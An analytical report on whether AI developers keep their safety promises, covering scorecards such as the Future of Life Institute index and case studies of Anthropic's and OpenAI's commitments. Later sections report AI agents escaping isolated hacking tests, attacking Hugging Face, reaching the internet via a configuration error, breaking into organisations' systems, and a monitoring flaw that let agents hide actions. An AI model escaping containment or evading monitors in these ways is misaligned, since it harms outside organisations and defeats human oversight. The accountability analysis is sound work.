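The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was much easier to score, because it only required checking whether a company had a published framework on a given day. In February 2025, the month of the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracked which signatories had one. This was an early result on a narrow question.

Later evidence suggests that some companies failed even this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, had no published framework in June 2026, some 16 months after the deadline. It also recommended that Mistral, another signatory, publish a full framework.

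SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates the content of the frameworks, including how a company identifies risks, whether it has set measurable thresholds for the risk it will tolerate, how it plans to reduce risks, and who in the company is responsible. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in its own index, but had its own reviewers do the grading. Because of this overlap, if both groups find a company's framework weak, the second finding adds only limited independent evidence.

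These ratings help readers judge whether a framework would work if the company followed it, but they can't establish that the company will follow it.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index that covers much more than frameworks. The Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

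Its staff first collected documents, test results, news reports and other groups' research. In April they sent the companies a 35-question survey on matters hard to research from outside, such as whistleblower protection and ties between a company and its outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

A panel of seven academics and policy experts then reviewed the evidence, and each gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about. The indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so a reviewer could count one far more heavily than the others. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

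| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
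| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" here means how well a company has prepared for models that match or exceed human abilities. It was the weakest domain across the industry, while the three leading companies all got their best grades for sharing information. Companies may be doing the easier things first, but reviewers who rely on published material may also recognise good disclosure more easily than good preparation.

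The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some did so by making a pause depend on what competitors do. This finding is more useful to a forecaster than any of the grades because it specifically concerns costly commitments.

Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, although it dropped its pause commitment in between. Even if that change had lowered its grade for safety frameworks by a whole letter, say from an A- to a B-, its overall score would have fallen by only one sixth of a point, which a modest improvement in another domain would have cancelled out. The two editions are only roughly comparable, because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer in the meantime.

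### Why a high score is weak evidence of willingness

Suppose a scorecard has 30 equally weighted items, of which 27 require little sacrifice from a company and three require a large one. A company that meets only the 27 scores 90%. A company that meets the three demanding items but misses three of the others also scores 90%, although it has given much better evidence that it will accept a loss.

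Protecting model weights is the main costly promise in the White House commitments, but it accounts for only three of the scorecard's 30 indicators. A company that met the other 27 and did nothing to protect its weights would have scored 90%, higher than any of the 16 companies assessed.

One remedy is to give costly items more weight. If each counted ten times as much as a non-costly one, the first firm would score 27 out of 57, or 47%, and the second 54 out of 57, or 95%. But there is no obvious reason to choose ten rather than three or thirty. It would be simpler to publish the results for the costly items separately.

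Even then, the list contains only what the companies agreed to. Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. Some had found that states usually comply with their international agreements despite very little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement was not very important. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepted the finding but argued that the conclusion didn't follow, because states choose which treaties to sign and mostly sign ones that require little change.

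They compared this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds about the same number in both. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can't tell from the number of mistakes whether the cuts did harm.

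For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues called *depth*, or how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggested estimating it from the situation when the treaty was signed or from the trend beforehand. By that standard, many well-kept agreements were shallow. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required those cuts.

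Deeper agreements give states more reason to cheat. "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" models two countries with tariffs of 100%. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% holds if cheating brings two rounds of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The paper's historical evidence is mixed. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was highly ambitious, and its signatories broke it repeatedly. One Japanese cruiser was 20% over its announced size. But some deep cuts in nuclear and conventional forces around 1990 had no provision for enforcement. The paper doubts that these were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway. It also concedes that finding a flaw in its opponents' statistics does not prove that enforcement matters.

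Several of the AI indicators look shallow in this sense. All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues observe that the market clearly encourages this, since a company selling a model wants people to know what the model can do.

Bayes' rule can illustrate how little a forecaster learns when a developer keeps an easy promise. Suppose again that a developer has a 40% chance of being reliable, and that 95% of reliable developers and 90% of unreliable ones would meet some easy scorecard item. If this developer meets it, the chance that it is reliable rises only to 41%. If it fails, the chance falls to 25%, because unreliable developers are twice as likely to fail. Failing an easy item is therefore more informative than meeting it, provided that the developer actually failed and did not just say nothing about it. A missing framework counts as an actual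 failure because the developer promised to publish one.

### Companies that would have done it anyway

High scores among signatories could also reflect which kinds of companies choose to sign. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) examined whether states comply with treaties because they signed them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Beth Simmons had earlier found that signatories were up to 27% less likely than other countries to impose such restrictions, after allowing for the differences she could measure.

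Von Stein found that the share of countries with restrictions began to fall steeply about four years before they signed, from 70% to 31%. After she adjusted for other measurable factors, countries in those four years behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. The Fund encouraged members to sign after they had removed their restrictions, which is why much of the change came before the promise. After adjusting for unmeasurable influences, such as a government's commitment to open markets, she concluded that the promise itself had little effect.

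Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed her statistical method and argued that a treaty can both select willing states and constrain them after they sign. They are right that selection doesn't rule out constraint. A government that already favours open markets may still find it harder to reverse course once it has signed.

The White House scores fit a similar pattern. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was closer to what the commitments required. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the rest. This doesn't establish that joining made them safer, because the members are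 mostly the largest developers, which have the most staff to write and publish documents.

The study's design could not separate the two explanations, because the automated search looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed. A company could therefore earn a point for something it was already doing. A better test would record what each company did before signing and compare it with similar companies that didn't sign. That comparison may be impossible because there are so few leading AI developers, but recording what companies did before signing needs only an archive of old web pages.

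A forecaster can reasonably ignore why a company behaves well while its circumstances stay the same. If a company tests its models because testing also uncovers faults that annoy customers, it will probably keep testing with or without a promise. But its record of testing doesn't help predict what it will do when a test result means it should shelve a finished product.

New laws create the same difficulty. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. If a law requires a company to publish a framework, publishing one is good evidence that the company obeys that law, but little evidence of whether it would do more than the law requires.

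### Objections to the scorecards

Mistral came last in the 2026 index and complained that the method penalises open models. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company said its customers can adapt its models and add whatever safety controls they need, because it releases the weights. It also argued that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe.

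One indicator in the index is whether a developer prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which a developer that gives away the weights can hardly do. Open weights do let outsiders verify a model by testing it without permission, which they would need from a closed company. But a company cannot take back weights it has released, so its decision before release matters even more.

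The complaint also explains only part of Mistral's grade. The safeguards indicator belongs to the "current harms" domain, where Mistral got an F. A B- there, the best grade any company received in that domain, would have raised its overall score from 0.33 to at most 0.78, still a D-. Mistral also failed on safety frameworks and governance, and a company that releases open weights can still publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which also release open models, both scored higher.

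Another objection is that the grades depend too much on the reviewers. Axios pointed out that several panel members, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, are prominent for their worries about advanced AI. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a published D+ means that three reviewers all gave a D+ or that they disagreed sharply and gave a B, a D and an F.

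The institute responds that it chooses expert reviewers without conflicts of interest, gives them a fixed standard for each grade, and publishes the evidence they used. A strict panel would also lower every company's grade, so the ranking is probably more trustworthy than the grades, the highest of which was a C+. Reviewers who share an outlook could still affect the ranking on some items. For instance, one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement against developing superintelligence that the institute promotes. This measures agreement with a policy more than it measures conduct.

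A fixed list of yes-or-no questions removes only some of this discretion. The White House study still required judgment in writing the criteria, settling 117 disagreements and deciding to weight every indicator equally. Publishing all 480 scores with their justifications was the more effective safeguard, because a reader who disagrees can change a score and recalculate.

The most serious criticism of scorecards is that they reward written policies over conduct. This applies fully to the White House study, which used only what the companies had released about themselves. It applies only partly to the Future of Life Institute, which also used safety tests by outside groups, incident records and investigative journalism, and whose reviewers didn't give full credit just for having a document. They found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release,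 so a breach did not commit it to any action. They also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, although its written whistleblowing policy was reasonable.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot check individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Because companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their weights, it instead looked at how they test their models for dangerous hacking abilities. That is a sensible substitute for some purposes, but a company can test a model's hacking skills well and still leave its own weights poorly guarded.

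### What scorecards do well

A scorecard is much more useful as a record than as a forecast. To score a promise, someone has to find the exact text, save it, and decide what would count as keeping it. Wang and colleagues did this for all 30 indicators, which let them contradict companies that said they had kept their promises. Meta said it had fulfilled the commitment to share information because it had published material about its models, but the researchers held that the commitment required sharing something beyond what was already public. Salesforce took credit for a programme that pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities, without saying that the programme covered its AI systems. Each company can dispute these readings, but it would now have to argue about the specific wording.

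Repeated editions also record changes. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition, so it could notice when several companies softened the same kind of pledge within a short period. Someone reading each new policy on its own would probably have seen a longer, more detailed document and missed what had been removed. Such comparisons depend on someone keeping the records up to date. AI Lab Watch, whose tracking of safety research the institute used, had last been updated in September 2025, so the institute had to add the later research itself.

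Scorecards can also prompt companies to disclose more. The institute publishes the survey replies in full, including information that the companies may not have released elsewhere. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that there was little or no interest in the survey at first, whereas more than half of the companies took part in 2026. The short-term trend is less clear. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five of the eight companies covered had already taken part in the December 2025 edition. Meta has since started to reply and xAI has stopped.

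Replying to the survey also raises a company's grade directly, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators. That is a reasonable way to encourage openness, but a reply doesn't show what the company would do under pressure. The Future of Life Institute advertises its recommendations as ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some, such as the recommendation that Anthropic restore its commitment to pause, would take much more. A company that wants a better grade with the least effort can skip a recommendation like that and publish a whistleblowing policy. An assessor reading the next edition should therefore check which recommendations each company has followed before looking at whether its grade has gone up.

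## What developers did when promises became expensive

The most direct evidence of whether a developer will accept a loss for safety is what it did when it had to choose. About a dozen such choices are public, most of them at Anthropic and OpenAI. In some, a company reworded or withdrew a promise before it fell due. In others, it gave something up although no promise required it to, which makes those cases harder to use in a forecast.

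### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Under this scheme, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its models if they advanced faster than it could put the matching safety procedures in place. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a similar passage, in which the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training.

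By May 2025, under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had promised to apply ASL-3 safeguards to any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction. If those safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If the interim measures also failed, Anthropic would take the model off the market or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until that model's security met the standard.

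Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the American government to act.

Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

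- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

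Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model, and a rival with poor safeguards is three months behind. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are well protected. This is also when it would probably lose the most customers by delaying.

Later versions softened the tone more than they changed the obligation. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and by July it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. An assessor could almost never show that a company had failed to consider pausing.

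Anthropic also refined the trigger. In April it explained that doubling the rate of progress meant doubling the overall pace of AI progress, and that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that it would not count the threshold as crossed while progress was steady or slowing, even if it estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It argued that a steady trend might well continue without accelerating. That argument is reasonable, but both changes ruled out interpretations under which Anthropic would have had to keep its promise sooner.

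### Why Anthropic withdrew it

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. It had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

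The other two reasons were that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, with little interest in safety rules, and that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. On the latter, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement, in a report, that model weights could not yet be secured against the most capable state attackers. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

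Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. The next level of safeguards was generally understood to mean protecting model weights against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of needing that protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to have it in place in time without stopping development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

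He thought that stopping alone would do little good. Some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and the public would probably see a false alarm because the evidence of danger was so ambiguous. He did not believe that a policy like this one would make any leading developer unilaterally pause or slow down significantly, whatever the policy promised.

If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have required a very damaging pause. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls, but outsiders cannot check whether he is right.

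Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy updates that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security and a written case about the risks, but not a pause. Anthropic published a report on the risks even though it had determined that the model did not cross the threshold. But the higher thresholds that worried Karnofsky depended on the same kind of judgement, and far more was at stake.

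Version 3.0 relieves the pressure by removing most of the consequences. A company can more easily admit that a model is dangerous if it doesn't have to stop as a result, but then the admission protects people only if somebody acts on it. The alternative is to keep the consequence and let somebody else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's new policy describes this as probably the best arrangement for the industry as a whole.

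### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had included an exception for reckless competitors. He regretted that people had come to see it as a binding promise to pause alone, and he held Anthropic responsible for that impression.

Critics reply that Anthropic's staff had encouraged the impression. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the person could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, another critic, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that if Anthropic had meant its commitments to depend on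 other companies, it could have said so directly.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to act on the old promise, and Habryka calls the old policy unworkable. Neither wanted Anthropic to stop solely because it had said it would. But they argue that Anthropic should lose some trust for abandoning the promise, even if that was the right decision, because people relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said he had never believed the policy.

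Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, so Mowshowitz overstates the change when he writes that it is now willing to reach the thresholds first unless others have committed to hold back. He is right, though, that the exception has become much wider. The old one depended on another developer creating a serious danger, whereas under the new policy a close competitor with weak safeguards is enough.

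On the available evidence, Anthropic rewrote this promise before it required the company to act. Anthropic had never declared that a model had crossed a threshold whose safeguards it could not provide. The employees' assurances don't change that classification, because they were not part of the published commitment, but they are a good reason to discount similar assurances about the next version. The policy was easy to amend. The chief executive and the responsible officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission. The policy had no waiting period in which outsiders could object.

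### Promises that depend on competitors

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause.

OpenAI's 2023 framework ruled out releasing models above "medium" risk. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework, adding that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI did not treat a model as "high" risk in biology until July 2025, so this change, too, came before a model had reached the threshold. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules again after the Hugging Face incident, so the 2025 clause may not govern its later decisions.

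Google DeepMind's promise had been loose from the start, and the company loosened it further in the February 2025 version. It described some of its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many others would have to do so, or who would decide.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. But it defined the threshold by whether the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta's model could fall below the threshold without becoming less capable.

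These clauses address a real problem, but each company judges for itself whether its rivals are careless, and it benefits from deciding that they are. An assessor should ask what evidence about competitors the company would need before relying on the clause, and whether it would publish that evidence first.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, or how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work over the next four years. The promise applied immediately, without a trigger, and keeping it meant giving up computing power that OpenAI could otherwise have used for products.

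In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, so this apparent breach may not be one. The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed the team 20 units, or an average of five a year. If it was using 500 units a year by 2025, it could have kept its promise that year with 1% of its computing power. OpenAI also has until July 2027 to deliver the full amount, and it could argue that safety research by other teams counts.

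The outcome is "cannot be told" unless OpenAI publishes how much computing power it had in July 2023 and how much it has since used for this work, although the reports and the end of the team suggest "broken". Outsiders could easily have checked the promise if OpenAI had committed to a number of processor-hours each year and published the total.

### Late and missing model reports

The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments promised to publish reports on significant new models. A report is a small burden compared with a pause, but a company may have to delay a launch to have one ready that day. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later, in mid-April. It explained the gap by saying that the March release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report and said that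 it was not a frontier model.

Both explanations rest on the wording of the White House text, which left out models behind the frontier and set no deadline. OpenAI so has a fair argument that it owed no report on GPT-4.1. Google's argument is weaker, because Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model and the public could already use it. Still, without a deadline, an assessor can call Google's report late but can't prove that Google broke the commitment.

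Anthropic has recorded some small breaches of its own policy. Reviewing its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the danger minimal and then extended the testing interval to six months. Few companies volunteer such failings, so this is some evidence of honesty. It also shows that a company may relax a rule when following it becomes difficult.

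### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

The clearest case of a kept promise dates from May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to a new model because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model was safe. Under its policy, that was enough reason to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, even though Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

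Much of the work went into classifiers, separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's replies and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky says engineers had to build the classifiers into live products and keep them cheap to run. He says other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partners selling the model on other platforms ran the same checks. He believes that Anthropic would not have become so resistant to misuse without something very like the policy.

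He worked on the policy, so he had an interest in saying this. But in the same essay he doubts whether the result was worth all the effort, which makes his claim more believable. If he is right, a promise changed a developer's behaviour.

The promise was affordable, however. Anthropic said that it had introduced the safeguards "at reasonable costs", without giving a figure. It had expected that meeting the security standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. It did not have to hold the model back while competitors sold theirs, so the case is better evidence of Anthropic's ability to prepare than of its willingness to give up revenue.

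The security half of the promise is also less clear-cut. On 14 May 2025, shortly before applying the safeguards, Anthropic changed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle model weights. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that criminals were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to steal it. Karnofsky adds that staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and that protecting the weights against Anthropic's own technical employees was unrealistic in the time available.

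Anthropic kept its promise on misuse, but it rewrote part of its security promise days before it had to comply. The reasoning for the amendment may be correct, but someone who read only the announcement of the safeguards would have missed the change.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic refused a demand from the United States Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) for permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic would not agree to mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that its contracts with the department had never included either.

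The government had already threatened to punish a refusal. The day after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors too. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Defense Department almost immediately.

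Anthropic kept a limit it had set before the dispute and accepted a loss that outsiders could see, although the limit was in its terms of business and not in its safety framework. The law did not require the refusal, and all the government's pressure was against it. Admiration from staff and customers may have offset some of the loss. Even so, an unreliable company would have found it much easier to give in, so the refusal is one of the stronger signals in the record.

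A forecaster should be careful about inferring from Anthropic's refusal that it would also pause development. Anthropic let a competitor take a customer, which Karnofsky's account of the race might not lead one to expect, but it kept training models and selling them to everyone else. A pause would have affected the whole business. Mowshowitz credits the company for the refusal but, consistent with the evidence so far, he sees more hope in a developer taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later.

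### Pauses after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a supposedly isolated test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had since paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said that for two weeks it stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release, and that it did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August.

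OpenAI made these decisions after an incident that harmed another company. It had not promised to stop training if its agents escaped, but a promise in its 2025 framework covered part of the same period. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached its "critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 it said that it could not rule out that level of hacking ability in a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it said that Astra had reached the level, and two days later it began to release the model with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted.

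This is a rare case of a developer declaring that its own most serious trigger had been met. If the safeguards were adequate, OpenAI kept its promise and accepted a delay of a few weeks. But OpenAI itself judged that they were adequate, so outside assessors still have to class the case as "cannot be told".

The second pause followed another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* takes the 11-day figure from OpenAI's own statement. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began on about 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which would mean that OpenAI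 waited more than two weeks before pausing. That date may be a misprint.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws, tightened its networks and barred internet access during frontier training. It also said it found no easy way for agents to have escaped without its monitors noticing. If that account is accurate, the pause had a real purpose, and OpenAI would have been reckless to skip it.

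The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed about three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

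OpenAI had several reasons to pause besides any promise. It had an ongoing security problem, it had to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a United States senator was investigating the first attack. Altman had also just pledged to admit embedded evaluators. An unreliable developer might well have paused for 11 days too. The pause is better evidence of how OpenAI reacts to an embarrassing failure than of whether it would stop because a test result crossed a threshold.

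OpenAI may have given up more in another decision that month. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. If the model was otherwise ready, shelving it was costly. But the decision is hard to attribute to caution alone, because a model that does not stay within its instructions is also a poor product, and after two escapes a third would have been disastrous for the company.

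In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. At the end of August, it announced that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error) for several weeks. Its policy did not specifically require this. Anthropic had said it would strongly consider pausing, and either pausing or carrying on would have been consistent with that statement.

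These pauses lasted days or weeks and followed incidents, so they do not refute Karnofsky's prediction that no company would slow down significantly on its own because of its safety policy. They do show that a large developer can stop part of its training at short notice and survive, which weakens any later claim that a short pause is impossible.

### A short and uneven record

No publicly known case combines a promise made in advance, a trigger the company declared, and the loss of months of revenue to keep the promise. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards meet the first condition and largely meet the second. Its dispute with the Pentagon involved a lot of money but no danger threshold. Forecasters therefore have no direct examples for estimating how often developers honour the most expensive kind of promise.

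The cases are not independent. Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of them, and OpenAI's two pauses grew out of related security failures. The record also includes only cases that became public, so it would omit a developer that quietly shelved a dangerous model or ignored a worrying test.

The companies supplied most of the information about costs, and outsiders can't convert "reasonable costs" or a two-week pause into dollars without knowing the companies' plans. The developer also decided whether the trigger had been met, except in the Pentagon dispute and the incidents that others could see. Anthropic's own adviser has described the pressure on that decision, so "trigger never declared" should not be reassuring by itself.

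In the table, "no promise" means the company had not committed in advance to do what it did, so none of the five outcomes applies.

| Case | Earlier promise | Trigger | Known cost | What the company did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pausing | Pause if safeguards fall behind | None declared that it could not meet | Potentially years of delay | Withdrew the promise in February 2026 | Rewritten before it fell due |
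| OpenAI, release rules | No release above "medium" risk | Not declared before the change | Delayed releases | Added a clause about competitors in 2025 | Rewritten before it fell due |
| Google DeepMind, precautions | Put a model on hold or add other protocols | None declared | Delayed development | Made some precautions depend on others | Rewritten before it fell due |
| Meta, critical models | Stop development if the risk remains | None declared | An abandoned model | Weakened its pledge, according to the Future of Life Institute | Rewritten before it fell due |
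| OpenAI, superalignment | 20% of computing power secured by July 2023 | Applied at once, over four years | Computing power for products | Reportedly gave far less; dissolved the team | Cannot be told; signs of a breach |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Report on significant models | Public release | A later launch | Published about three weeks late | Cannot be told; no deadline |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | Report on significant models | Release of a frontier model | Staff time | Published no report; denied it was a frontier model | Trigger never declared |
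| Anthropic, test interval | Tests every three months | The date | Staff time | Finished three days late; extended the interval | Broken, slightly |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 misuse safeguards | Safeguards if danger cannot be ruled out | Declared in May 2025 | "Reasonable", by its own account | Introduced them | Kept |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 security | Protection against theft, including by most insiders | Declared in May 2025 | Security staff and controls | Excluded more insiders days earlier | Partly rewritten before it fell due |
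| Anthropic, Pentagon | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Demand to drop them | Contract worth up to $200 million, and other business | Refused | Kept |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Halt at "critical" until safeguards are specified | Declared in September 2026 | Some weeks of restricted work | Restricted the model, then released it | Cannot be told |
| OpenAI, August pause | None found | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks of some training | Paused, then resumed | No promise |
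| OpenAI, September pause | None found | A second escape | 11 days of training and internal use | Paused, then resumed on 1 October | No promise |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | None found | Poor results in internal tests | An October launch | Shelved the release | No promise |
| Anthropic, training environments | None found | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks of some training | Paused them | No promise |

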